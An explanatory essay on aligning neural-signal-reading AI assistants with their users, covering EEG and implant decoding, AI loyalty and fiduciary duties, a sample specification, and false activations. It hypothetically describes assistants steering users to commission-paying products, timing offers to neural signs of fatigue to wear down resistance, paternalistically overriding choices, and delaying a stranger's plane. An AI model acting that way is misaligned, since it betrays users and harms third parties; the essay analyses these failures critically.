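# Aligning personal AI assistants that read neural signals with their user's goals

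## What these assistants are and what they can read today

A personal AI assistant that reads neural signals is a program that acts on one person's behalf, guided partly by measurements of that person's nervous system. The program is usually a large language model with access to tools such as e-mail, a calendar or a web browser. The measurements can come from a headband or from electrodes inside the skull. Researchers have worked for decades on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that turn brain activity into commands for a machine, mostly for people who have lost the use of their limbs or voice. Older systems moved a cursor or picked out letters. Some newer ones pass the resulting command to an AI agent, which can carry out a whole task from a short request. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend, then becomes partly a measurement problem,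 because some of the evidence about what the user wants comes from a noisy instrument, and the user does not control everything it picks up.

### From sensor to action

Ana, the example from here on, is an invented user who wears a headband with a few electrodes and lets an assistant handle her mail, calendar and purchases. The electrodes record her electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. The assistant shows her a draft reply accepting a dinner invitation. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the chain of events from that moment to the assistant's next step into five stages.

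The headband first records a signal. Software then filters out anything that did not come from the brain, such as blinks, a clenched jaw or mains hum, and reduces the rest to a few features, such as the strength of the rhythm in each frequency band. A decoder, which is a model trained on labelled recordings, turns those features into an estimate that Ana is probably tired and probably disliked the draft. The last step is an action whose result the user sees. In a classic BCI, a cursor or a wheelchair moved. Here, the assistant combines the decoder's estimate with the text of the invitation, Ana's calendar and its prior, meaning whatever it assumed she wanted before any signal came in. It may then send the reply, rewrite it or ask her.

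The assistant in this set-up receives a label, perhaps with a confidence score, rather than Ana's brain waves, and a wrong label looks just like a right one. If the filter fails to remove the signal from a jaw clench, the decoder may report displeasure that Ana never felt, and a capable language model will reason from that mistake. Chen and colleagues warn that such artifacts can trigger actions the user did not intend. They add that language models also make plausible errors, which do more damage when the model chains several actions together. A better language model helps reduce those errors, but it can do little about a wrong label unless the decoder also passes on a measure of its uncertainty.

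### The sensors compared

| Sensor | What it can support | Noise | Who uses it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp EEG | Rough states such as alertness; responses to events; choices from a short menu | High: the skull blurs the signal and muscles drown it | Buyers of headbands and headphones; researchers |
| Muscle sensors at the wrist | Hand and finger movements, including slight ones | Fairly low, though the band can shift | Users of gesture wristbands |
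| Brain scanners | Where in the brain activity occurs; in the laboratory, some language | Sensitive to head movement; scanners that track blood flow lag by seconds | Hospitals and researchers |
| Implanted electrodes | Intended movement and attempted speech | Lowest, but the signal can degrade over time | Mostly trial participants with paralysis |
| Heart rate, skin conductance, gaze | Arousal, sleep, where a person is looking | Clean measurement, ambiguous meaning | Owners of smartwatches and some earbuds |

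Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* explains that each scalp (EEG) electrode picks up the averaged firing of huge numbers of neurons, whereas an implant records from specific groups of them. In *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026) judge EEG too coarse for anything beyond clicks, switches and selection tasks. It can work well for those tasks, and healthy volunteers have used it to spell more than 60 characters, or about twelve words, a minute. Many of these systems make each option on a screen flicker at its own frequency. The visual cortex follows the frequency of the option the user is looking at, so the decoder only has to detect that frequency. In *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (2024), five participants used flickering keywords to steer a conversation with an AI system,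 and one strongly agreed that the flicker strained their eyes. Chen and colleagues estimate that 15 to 30% of BCI users never gain reliable control, even after long training.

Implants do far better. Peracha and colleagues followed a 45-year-old man, T15, whose amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles) had left him paralysed and made his speech very hard to understand. He has four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the brain area that controls the speech muscles. Over 22 months at home, he used the system for more than 4,000 hours, communicated at up to 60 words a minute and kept a full-time job. His decoder still makes mistakes. When he took a sentence to the final version of the correction screen, he spent an average of 62 seconds there, and he marked 59% of those sentences as fully correct afterwards. He operated the system's interface with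 an eye tracker and kept the neural cursor for his own computer, which has smaller buttons.

Wrist sensors record the nerve's command after it has reached the muscle. They pick up little beyond what the hand is doing or about to do, which is an advantage if the assistant needs only clicks and gestures. Meta bought the neural-interface start-up CTRL-Labs and Samsung has invested in neural wristbands, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Brain-sensing wearables surge into regulatory grey zone, new analysis warns*. Watches and earbuds already contain heart-rate sensors, but a pulse of 110 could equally come from a tempting offer, a frightening e-mail or a flight of stairs. Brain scanners remain laboratory instruments for this purpose. Chen and colleagues describe BrainLLM, which generates text from functional magnetic resonance imaging, a technique that tracks blood oxygen in the brain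 and needs a machine the size of a small room.

### Commands, reactions and states

What an assistant may reasonably do with a signal depends on how the signal arose, often more than on the sensor. Some signals are deliberate commands, which the user can choose not to produce. Nancy Smith, paralysed from the neck down after a car crash, played simple melodies through an implant by imagining playing an on-screen keyboard. Users of Synchron's implant pick options on a screen by imagining a foot movement.

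EEG can pick up involuntary reactions, which appear as small voltage changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a person perceiving something. The neuroethicist Marcello Ienca told Scientific American that these changes could reveal how attention and decision-making relate to that thing. One such reaction is the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief response to perceiving a mistake, whether one's own or a machine's. If Ana watches her assistant decline a dinner she wanted to attend, her headband may record an ErrP, in which case she has given feedback without choosing to.

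General states such as fatigue or focus build up over minutes and are not tied to a single event. Consumer headsets mostly report states of this kind, and the evidence behind their scores can be thin. Chen and colleagues describe NeuroChat, a tutoring chatbot that adjusts its material to an "engagement" level computed from three EEG rhythms. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) used a related score, the ratio of faster to slower rhythms, on high-school students working with and without AI help. The score did not differ significantly between tasks. The paper suggests that the formula may be too simple, though such a small pilot could easily have missed a real effect. Either way, builders cannot assume that an "engagement" score measures how engaged a user is.

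Commands and reactions are also not always distinct. Smith had a second implant in a region involved in planning, and her system learned to detect her intention to play, hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried. She said it felt as though the keys "just automatically hit themselves". Synchron's researchers report, in unpublished work, that they can decode an error signal just before a user selects the wrong option. Acting on either signal makes the system faster, but it means acting on something the user has not yet decided to send.

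### Reading, stimulation and closed loops

All of this is reading, which means the device measures neural activity without changing it. Stimulation, which Ana's headband cannot do, changes the activity directly with electric current, magnetic fields or ultrasound. Doctors have for decades used implants that deliver electrical pulses deep in the brain to treat symptoms such as the tremor of Parkinson's disease (Swetlitz, Rai and Tong, *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy*).

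It can, however, form part of a closed loop, in which the system measures the user, acts, and measures the effect of its action. The engineer Maryam Shanechi is working towards a psychiatric version that would track symptoms, stimulate the brain, and record its response. A loop does not need stimulation. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes the Neurable One, a pair of headphones with 12 EEG sensors that changes its sound when the wearer's attention drifts and then keeps measuring. Ana's assistant closes a loop whenever it chooses what to show her and learns from her reaction. From then on, its own choices partly shape the signals it learns from.

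### NeuroSkill, a working system

NeuroSkill, from the MIT Media Lab, is a published system close to what Ana has. Kosmyna and Hauptmann released it as open-source software in March 2026 (*NeuroSkill™*). A consumer headset, such as a Muse headband, sends its signal to an app on the user's computer. The app cleans and timestamps the signal, then runs it through ZUNA, a pretrained EEG model. ZUNA turns each stretch of signal into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar stretches. The user also attaches short labels to moments ("working", "finished a call"), and a second model embeds the labels.

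A search engine links the labels to the recordings. Given the query "work", it finds labels with a similar meaning, looks up the recordings from those moments, finds other moments with similar recordings, and returns the labels near them. The match can be loose. In the paper's example, the map for "work" contains "writing" and "drawing charts", but also "watching video" and "done with gaming". Two recordings may be similar because the person was in the same frame of mind both times, or because they were sitting in the same chair with the headband at the same angle.

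A program called NeuroLoop connects the language model to the rest of the system. Plain-text files list the commands the model can use to query the user's states, and NeuroLoop fetches the data, places it in the model's prompt and runs the resulting actions. By default the whole system, including the language model, runs on the user's machine. Users can connect a commercial model instead, but the data then falls under that provider's terms. The agent may rewrite its own instructions and much of NeuroLoop's code, but not the read-only core or the stored record of the user's states.

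In one demonstration, the user types that they feel sad. NeuroLoop retrieves the current EEG-derived state and recent labels, stores a new label and replies. When the user adds that they are tired, it retrieves their sleep data too. It can then propose a guided exercise and lead the user through it with speech and notifications. It waits for the user to confirm, though according to the paper it can also "insist", depending on how severe the prompt is. In the demonstration files, NeuroLoop always pushes towards some action once the user mentions a state. This fits poorly with the paper's own motivating case, in which a traveller stranded at an airport would be best served by an assistant that says it is available and then leaves them alone.

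Kosmyna and Hauptmann show that the parts of their system can work together. They report no user study, no measurement of how often the state estimates are right, and no comparison between the agent with EEG and the same agent without it. That comparison would be the most useful, because the user in the demonstration had already typed that they felt sad, and a language model can answer that kindly without a headband. Kosmyna and Hauptmann acknowledge noisy recordings, misplaced electrodes and gaps in the data, and they caution that EEG models trained mostly on clinical recordings may do worse on healthy people. In their ethics statement, they rule out manipulation and promise safety studies before any commercial deployment. Nobody has yet published a test of these commitments.

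### Where things stand in late 2026

Implants are still rare. Swetlitz and colleagues reported in May 2026 that recipients numbered in the hundreds and that just a few companies had approval to go beyond clinical trials, for limited uses. Some recipients already use a chatbot to communicate. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* described in 2025 how Brad Smith, who has ALS and a Neuralink implant, let the chatbot Grok suggest and draft his replies.

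Neuralink has since moved from assistants that draft to an agent that acts. In a post of 29 October 2026, which Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* summarises, the company described eight prototypes that its engineers built in 72 hours at a participant's home. With one, he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer. Another detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer presses a button to start. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink tried these features with one person and has published no figures on how reliably the agent gets the right command. For text, the company reports 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in one participant's first week (*Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для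 управления компьютером силой мысли*, 2026). Even if that error rate is tolerable in conversation, it may be too high for instructions to an agent that controls the whole computer.

Consumer neurotechnology companies now outnumber medical ones by 153 to 118, according to a count by the Centre for Future Generations, and nearly 65% of the consumer companies use EEG. *Neurable Launches $499 AI Headphones That Read Brain Waves* (Leong, 2026) reports that the Neurable One headphones went on sale in October 2026 for $499 and that Neurable plans to license the sensors to other manufacturers. The company says the headphones do not read thoughts or mood.

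Other companies want to turn healthy people's thoughts into text without surgery, but most of what they offer is still a forecast. New Atlas' *This mind-reading beanie could make keyboards obsolete* reports that Sabi, a Californian start-up, forecasts a beanie that types about 30 words a minute from thought by the end of 2026. Jacobs, in *Typing with your brain*, adds that Sabi plans at least 70,000 sensors per hat and claims 100,000 hours of recordings from 100 volunteers, but calls performance an open question. Conduit trains thought-to-text models on data from non-invasive sensors. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), Conduit researcher Bashkansky predicts a headband in 2027 that turns passing thoughts into instructions for a coding agent, AI models in 2030 that take in neural data directly, and two-way links by 2035. She calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible.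 As evidence, she reports that the similarity between predicted and actual text rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data. Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor, and the trend alone does not show when the output will be good enough to act on. Merge Labs, in which OpenAI has invested, is at an earlier stage. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it expects AI to make up for "limited and noisy signals".

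### Three alignment questions

Suppose Ana's assistant buys her a train ticket to the coast. It may have misunderstood her because the decoder mistook a moment of interest in a photograph for a wish to travel. It may have understood her but served someone else, by picking the more expensive of two fares because the seller pays the assistant's maker a commission. Or it may have manipulated her, by holding the offer back until the headband showed that she was tired and then repeating it until the signs of resistance faded. In that last case, she might even say that she wanted the ticket, and the recordings might be consistent with that. An assistant can therefore fail by misunderstanding its user, by serving someone else, or by manipulating its user's mind, and a system that avoids any two of these failures can still have the third.

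## Specifying whose goals the assistant serves

Judging whether Ana's assistant misunderstood her, or served a seller at her expense, requires an account of what serving her would have meant. The standard "It does what Ana wants" gives no single answer, even for a task as simple as ordering coffee.

### Four readings of what Ana wants

In January, Ana told the assistant to reorder her usual kilo of coffee whenever she ran low. In March, after weeks of poor sleep, she told it she wanted to get down to one cup a day. It is now April, and she is nearly out of coffee. As she scrolls through her messages, she sees an advertisement for an espresso machine, and the decoder detects a burst of interest. The assistant can also read her sleep data, which suggest that she would do best with no caffeine.

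An assistant that follows the user's instructions buys the kilo of coffee. One that follows her momentary preference buys the espresso machine, one that serves the goal she endorsed on reflection buys a small bag, and one that looks after her long-term interests buys decaf. Gabriel (2020) weighs these targets against one another, under slightly different names, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

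The advantage of following Ana's instructions is that she chose the words, but software can take them too literally. Gabriel gives the example of an artificial agent that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and circled endlessly to collect them instead of finishing the race. An assistant that follows what Ana meant does better, since she presumably did not mean the January order to apply after she changed her mind. But people's intentions can also rest on a mistake, and a fast agent will face choices about which its user never formed any intention.

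Momentary preferences could fill that gap. Gabriel discusses revealed preferences, those shown by a person's behaviour, which an assistant can pick up as events unfold. But any piece of behaviour fits many different sets of preferences. Ana's burst of interest could mean that she wants the machine, likes the photograph or remembers a friend's kitchen. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have had little may learn to want less. A neural reaction is even weaker evidence of preference than a choice, because Ana gave up nothing to have it and because a person can want something without liking it, or the reverse.

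Gabriel's closest equivalent to goals endorsed on reflection is informed preferences, or what Ana would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Somebody then has to work out what that Ana would say, and the real Ana cannot easily dispute the answer. It is safer to count only goals that she has stated after having time to think, and that she can take back. She will never state a goal about most things, and some of her stated goals will rest on bad information, but she can check the assistant's claims about her goals against a dated record.

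Gabriel sees much in favor of aligning an assistant with its user's long-term interests. People disagree about what a rational person would choose, but they broadly agree that health, security, relationships and autonomy make a life go better, and an assistant that served those interests would not help its user harm herself. But because autonomy is one of those interests, they can conflict. If the assistant swaps Ana's coffee for decaf without asking, it helps her sleep but takes away her say in the matter. An action can also be in a person's interest without being permissible, as theft can be.

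Gabriel favours principles that combine a person's own direction with fixed constraints. A builder who follows this approach would rank the four targets instead of picking one. The ranking is useful only if its goals are Ana's and not those of the company that wrote the software.

### AI loyalty

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones clear and puts the user's interests first. They argue that software could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. Its conflicts of interest come instead from the company behind it.

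Most of their criteria concern value alignment. Designers should remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the maker money, and the system should prominently show any that remain. The maker should disclose what the system optimises so that users or auditors can compare it with the user's own goals. Preferably, the user can also adjust trade-offs, such as between price and speed. Ideally, the system learns its values from the user's revealed preferences and asks for input when necessary.

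The other criteria concern decisions and data. The system should explain the decisions it makes without the user, in terms that let her intervene. It should track where data came from and who has rights over it. It should have "extreme regard for privacy" in what it stores and shares, and warn the user when an action carries a privacy risk.

An assistant that reads signals from a headband needs two changes to this list. First, Gabriel's objections apply to learning values from revealed preferences, so the assistant should treat whatever it learns that way as a guess for Ana to confirm. Second, the record of where data came from should also cover her wishes. "Ana typed this" and "the decoder inferred this at 60% confidence" are different kinds of evidence, but both reach the language model as text in its prompt, and it can tell them apart only if the record is included.

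Aguirre and colleagues also argue that if revenue depends on how the assistant operates, it will eventually conflict with loyalty to the user. They would tie revenue to whether people use the assistant, by bundling it with a device or selling subscriptions. That removes the commission on Ana's coffee, but the maker still has an interest in keeping her subscribed. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, distinguishes three kinds of measure that a developer might optimise. Feedback that tracks benefit to the user creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect proxy for benefit, and relying on them is mainly a failure of competence. Metrics tied to retention or monetisation create a real conflict, because an assistant can keep its users by making them dependent on it.

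### A dishwasher, bought twice

Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School, illustrates loyalty with the example of Bob, who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent compares machines on the things he cares about, such as price, efficiency and reliability, and recommends the one that suits him best. A disloyal agent favours a machine from an advertising partner or from a manufacturer that pays the agent's provider a commission.

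Suppose that two dishwashers fit Bob's kitchen. Machine A is worth $100 more to him than it costs, and machine B is worth $80 more. B's manufacturer pays the agent's provider a $40 commission, and A's pays nothing. The agent scores each machine as its net value to Bob plus λ times the commission, where λ is the weight the agent gives the commission. A loyal agent has λ = 0 and picks A, but an agent with λ above 0.5 picks B, because 80 + 40λ then exceeds 100. Bob ends up $20 worse off and will probably never find out, since B washes dishes well.

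If λ is 0.3, B scores 92 and the agent recommends A, as a loyal agent would. But the next time two products are within $12 of each other, a $40 commission can determine which one the agent recommends. On Lange's account, the provider is already in breach. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she profits does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because her judgement rests on a conflict of interest. A customer who checks a handful of recommendations could therefore easily mistake a disloyal agent for a loyal one. A model trained on which recommendations brought in revenue could also acquire the same bias without anyone writing λ into the code.

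A headband would give the disloyal agent data on Bob's reaction to each price. The agent could use this to estimate the most he would pay, and pass the estimate to the seller.

### Fiduciary duties

Professions have long had rules for advisers whom the client cannot check. A fiduciary is a person or company that the law obliges to act with loyalty and care towards someone who depends on it. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains that the law imposes these duties where one side holds power over the other and no contract could spell out everything in advance. Both conditions apply to Ana, who cannot list every e-mail the assistant should answer or follow its reasoning each time. Courts turn the two broad duties into narrower ones for each field, and confidentiality recurs in medicine, law and company boards. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April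 2026) treats confidentiality as a third main duty for AI.

Loyalty to Ana rules out ranking train fares by commission. Care requires the maker to use a decoder good enough for whatever the assistant does with its output, and to find out whether it is. On Lange's account, a developer who could learn of a harm and does not has failed in care, even if its decisions turn out well. A company that sold an assistant like NeuroSkill without measuring how often the state estimates are right would fail in care for that reason alone. Confidentiality forbids telling the seller how Ana reacted to the espresso machine. Care and confidentiality can also conflict. Lange concedes that a developer that must detect what users cannot see has to watch them more closely. With neural data, that is a serious drawback.

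Benthall and Shekman turn the duties into a sequence of questions for designers and auditors. The first is what setting the system operates in, and the second is who its principals are, meaning the people it is there to serve. The next are how the designer assesses the principals' interests and, if there are several principals, how the designer combines them. Designers and auditors can check for loyalty and care only after answering these questions. Designers often avoid specifying the principals, and asking about them second exposes this. If Ana's employer pays for the headband, the designer has to write down whether the employer is also a principal and what happens when its interests conflict with hers.

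The law places duties on people and companies, not software, so the assistant's maker has to bear them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) would impose them on both the company that trains the model and the one that offers the agent to users. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products to the users' detriment. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to more, and would need the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions. The paper argues that disclosure alone would not be enough, because the user never sees the options that the agent passed over. The limit on data use would protect Ana most, since it would stop the maker from reusing her reactions for advertising or training without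 her consent. However, the framework would start with regulated sectors such as health care and finance, and tasks involving coffee or calendars belong to neither.

None of this is settled law in the United States. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act of June 2026 would forbid behaviour that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, but it remains a discussion draft. Genasci Smith and colleagues think that courts are unlikely to impose the duty on their own, because agency law requires the client to control the agent's actions directly. Marks thinks that courts can start now, because they have long recognised fiduciary relationships from the facts of a case. The relevant facts here are how the company designed and marketed the system, how the system presents itself and how users rely on it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the first concerns agency and the second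 a wider class of relationships built on trust. Until a court or legislature decides, companies can choose how much to promise. Participants at the Stanford workshop heard about three models: a fiduciary, a contractor with limited duties, and a technology provider that leaves all the risk with the user. Marks argues that a company that cultivates trust should not be able to disclaim fiduciary duties in its terms of service.

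Even a good statute would leave two gaps. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for disloyal agents, may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Lange's account also may not cover models that people run on their own machines. If Ana ran NeuroSkill that way, no company would hold her data or control her assistant, but there might be nobody who owed her any duty.

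### One client or four parties

*AI loyalty* and fiduciary law both start from a single client. A human agent in the legal model owes that client undivided loyalty, but *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling (2024) define alignment in terms of four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense in any of six ways.

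| Party favoured | Party that pays | Example with Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Ana | It steers her towards requests that are easy to fulfil |
| Assistant | Society | It feeds her soothing falsehoods, which she passes on |
| Ana | Society | It books ten restaurants so that she can choose on the night |
| Developer | Ana | It picks the fare that pays a commission |
| Developer | Society | The maker skips security checks, and criminals use its assistants for fraud |
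| Society | Ana | It reports her moods to the authorities as a precaution |

Gabriel and Keeling also list failures that harm someone and benefit nobody. A decoder that mistakes a clenched jaw for displeasure would be one of these. They do not list favouring Ana over the developer. Strong privacy protections may deprive the developer of valuable data, but they regard that as a commercial problem and not necessarily an ethical one.

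The two approaches agree about the commission but disagree about the ten restaurant bookings, which benefit Ana but leave strangers without a table. Exclusive loyalty to the user does not by itself rule out those bookings. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal". They leave what counts as disproportionate to principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation, which is reasonable as political theory but gives a builder little to implement.

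A designer can account for other people's claims by having the assistant weigh them against its user's interests or by limiting what the assistant may do. Limits suit a personal assistant better because Ana can read them and notice when the assistant applies one. She cannot see how interests are weighed, and a maker that is allowed to weigh hers against other people's can hide its own interests among theirs. Gabriel and Keeling themselves doubt that weighing is always right, and point to rights, such as other people's privacy, that an assistant should respect no matter what its user would gain by violating them.

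### Which limits a loyal assistant can keep

Few people would call a lawyer disloyal for refusing to help a client commit a crime. Aguirre and colleagues accept the same limit for software, but with some flexibility. For example, if a passenger rushing to hospital asks a self-driving car to go five miles an hour over the speed limit, the assistant could remind them that this is illegal and let them take responsibility. If such exceptions exist, the user has to take responsibility deliberately, and the assistant can't infer that they have done so from neural signals of impatience.

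A second limit on serving the user's goals is harm to others. Gabriel and Keeling trace it to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they wish unless they harm somebody else. A third limit is the maker's own safety rules. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) gives the example of an assistant that declines to give advice on self-harm.

Safety rules need scrutiny because a maker can present a business interest as a precaution. A rule against buying from unfamiliar shops looks suspicious if the maker's partners are exempt. Safety rules are compatible with loyalty if Ana can read them before she relies on the assistant and if they apply equally, regardless of who profits. The assistant must also tell her when it is refusing, because quietly doing a worse job would leave her relying on help she was not getting.

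### Three objections

Aguirre and colleagues take their hardest case from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A user has accidentally promised the same evening to his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. His loyal assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell would have the assistant weigh the consequences for everyone. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect the user's values and manners, and that most users would be appalled to learn that their assistant had delayed the plane. An advanced system could learn how much weight its user gives to other people, above a required minimum and within hard ethical limits.

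This reply works for considerate users. With an inconsiderate user, only the minimum and the hard limits protect other people, so the maker cannot leave the assistant to learn them from the user. Even these will not prevent some harms. One assistant that holds ten tables is a nuisance, but a million of them could leave people without an assistant unable to book, even if no single assistant broke a rule. Preventing this requires rules for the booking system and the market, beyond anything in Ana's specification.

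Fiduciary duty may also permit paternalism. Benthall and Shekman describe two legal models of loyalty, one in which the fiduciary obeys directions and one in which it uses its own discretion to serve the client's best interests. The second could justify the decaf. A headband makes paternalism more tempting, since the assistant can cite brain data as proof that it understands Ana better than she does. Erickson argues that a fiduciary asked for the best vape can supply the information with a warning, and keep refusal for egregious requests. Whether to refuse depends on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it falls on others. Gabriel and Keeling have a more useful formula for everyday errands: the assistant should benefit the user when she asks for it and in the way she expects.

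Some uses of discretion pass that test. Benthall and Shekman mention an e-mail provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. The provider carries out the instruction but keeps it reversible. Ana can also authorise interference in advance, for example by telling the assistant to hold any late-night purchase over $200 until morning.

The last difficulty is that people's goals change. Ana said that her March goal replaced part of her January instruction, but people usually change their minds without announcing it. The assistant can handle ordinary changes by dating every goal, letting old ones lapse and asking her to renew those that still matter. This does not help if Ana hopes for less because she has become used to having little, or because the assistant has gradually lowered her expectations. Lange warns that a system optimised for engagement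 can shift its users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A dated record shows when a goal changed but not what caused the change, so an assistant should not treat her new goals as proof that it has served her well.

### A short model specification

A model specification is a document that sets out how an AI system should behave and which consideration takes priority when two conflict. It must limit how often the assistant asks for approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that requiring approval for everything would defeat the purpose of an agent, and people who see constant prompts stop reading them. A specification for Ana's assistant could read as follows.

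1. The assistant serves Ana. No payment to its maker, and no interest of a seller, an advertiser or her employer, may change what it recommends, hides or does.
2. The law, serious harm to others and the maker's published safety rules limit what it will do for her. When it refuses, it tells her so and names the rule.
3. Within those limits, a clear and current instruction ranks first. A decoded command counts as an instruction only if there is good evidence that Ana meant to send it.
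4. Goals that she has stated and not withdrawn rank second. The assistant uses them to fill gaps in her instructions. If an instruction conflicts with one, it may say so once, but it may not override her.
5. Inferred wishes rank last, including everything inferred from her reactions and states. They may help it choose between options that her instructions and goals leave open, or prompt it to ask about something it has done or is about to do. They never count as consent, and never justify a purchase, a message or an unrequested offer.
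6. It protects her long-term interests by informing and warning her, unless she has authorised more in advance.
7. It must ask before acting if a standing instruction conflicts with a goal she stated later, or if an instruction has two readings with materially different results. It must also ask before any action that is hard to undo, costs more than a limit she has set, or gives anyone else her neural data or conclusions drawn from them. If she does not answer, it takes the most easily reversible course, which is usually to wait.
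8. It records which instruction, goal or inference lay behind each action, and Ana can read and correct the record.

Under these rules, the assistant asks Ana whether she wants the usual kilo of coffee in April or a smaller bag, because the standing instruction from January conflicts with the goal from March. It may add that her sleep data favour decaf. It does not bring up the espresso machine, because its only reason to do so would be a reaction she did not choose to share. If she asks for the kilo, the assistant buys it.

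## Telling a command from a stray thought or the assistant's own guess

Ana's specification counts a decoded command as an instruction only if there is good evidence that she meant to send it. The decoder can report a command while she is only thinking or chewing, and the assistant can fill gaps in a blurred signal with its own guess about what she wants. Unless the record distinguishes these cases from commands she meant to send, it will list them all as Ana's requests.

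### False activations

In a false activation, the system acts on a signal that the user did not mean as a command. Designers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold, even when he didn't want to. *When Noticing Is Not a Command* (Nguyen and Mayer, 2026) discusses a cleaning robot that reads its owner's EEG. When the owner notices a spill, the robot detects her reaction and starts cleaning, even though she has guests and would rather leave it for later.

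Even a very accurate decoder will often report commands its user never gave if it runs all day. Suppose Ana's decoder checks for a command once a second during her 16 waking hours, and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of the seconds that contain none. That is 57,600 checks a day, so she gets about 58 unwanted commands, or one every 17 minutes. The error rate would have to fall below 0.002% to bring that down to one a day.

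Real commands are also rare by comparison. If Ana sends 40 a day and the decoder catches 95% of them, the assistant receives 38 real commands and 58 false ones, so about six in ten are false.

One simple fix is to act only if the decoder reports the same command in two consecutive windows. If errors were independent, two matching false detections in a row would occur about once every 17 days, and the assistant would catch about 90% of real commands, with each taking an extra second. But EEG errors tend to come in runs. Jaw clenching or chewing lasts several seconds and corrupts every window it overlaps. Builders therefore have to count false activations over whole days of ordinary life, including meals, because accuracy on short laboratory trials is a poor guide to how often they occur.

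### Inner speech that leaks

Speech implants decode attempted speech, in which a person tries to say the words even if no intelligible sound comes out. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked whether these implants also pick up words that a person only thinks. Their four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS, including T15, the long-term home user, and the fourth, T16, had had a stroke.

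The researchers began with seven short words. In T12, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, a simple classifier identified the word 97.9% of the time when she tried to say it and 72.6% of the time when she only imagined saying it, compared with 14.3% by chance. The patterns for imagined words resembled those for attempted words but were weaker, so a decoder built for one could respond to the other. Decoders trained only on attempted speech recovered imagined sentences better than chance in all three participants tested.

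Inner speech can also be useful for sending commands, since attempting to speak tires people with weak muscles. Three participants imagined whole sentences while a decoder wrote them out in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Only two of the participants tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. T12 memorised a sequence of three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. During the wait, the researchers could decode each direction from one brain area better than chance. They could not do this when she had to remember a single arrow or redraw a shape, which suggests that she was silently repeating the sequence of directions as words.

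In another task, T15 and T16 counted coloured shapes on a grid, and the numbers the decoder produced rose as they counted. The researchers had limited the output to number words and treated each one separately, so the language model could not have supplied the rising order by itself.

The last test was closer to ordinary thinking. When the participants were asked to think of something verbal, such as a film quotation, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for T15 and 9.3 for T16. When they were asked to clear their minds, it still produced 5.8 and 4.6. Most of the text was gibberish, and nobody has decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought in this way. The researchers withheld the text because it might have been private and they could not tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts.

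The results for a cleared mind are more troubling for an assistant. The decoder produced about five words when the user meant to send none, and a language model can easily find a plausible request in five odd words. The study cannot show whether those words came from stray thoughts or from noise, but an assistant that acts on them does the same damage either way.

### Silence training and an unlocking phrase

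Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first is for people who control their implant by attempting to speak. Average activity in the motor cortex shifts when a person tries to say a word instead of imagining it, whatever the word is, even in the fourth participant, T17, who can move only his eyes. The researchers trained a network on attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and imagined sentences labelled as silence. On recorded data, the network largely kept its accuracy for attempted speech and reliably output silence for imagined speech. They have not yet confirmed this in real time.

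That method doesn't help users who want to use inner speech, so the researchers also built a lock that opens when the user imagines saying "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because it rarely comes up otherwise. T12 imagined 40 sentences with the phrase first and the same 40 without it, and the system behaved correctly in 79 of the 80 trials. Once unlocked, it had a word error rate of 43%, with a vocabulary of only 50 words. The phrase can show that a user is addressing the system, but the system may still decode the next words incorrectly.

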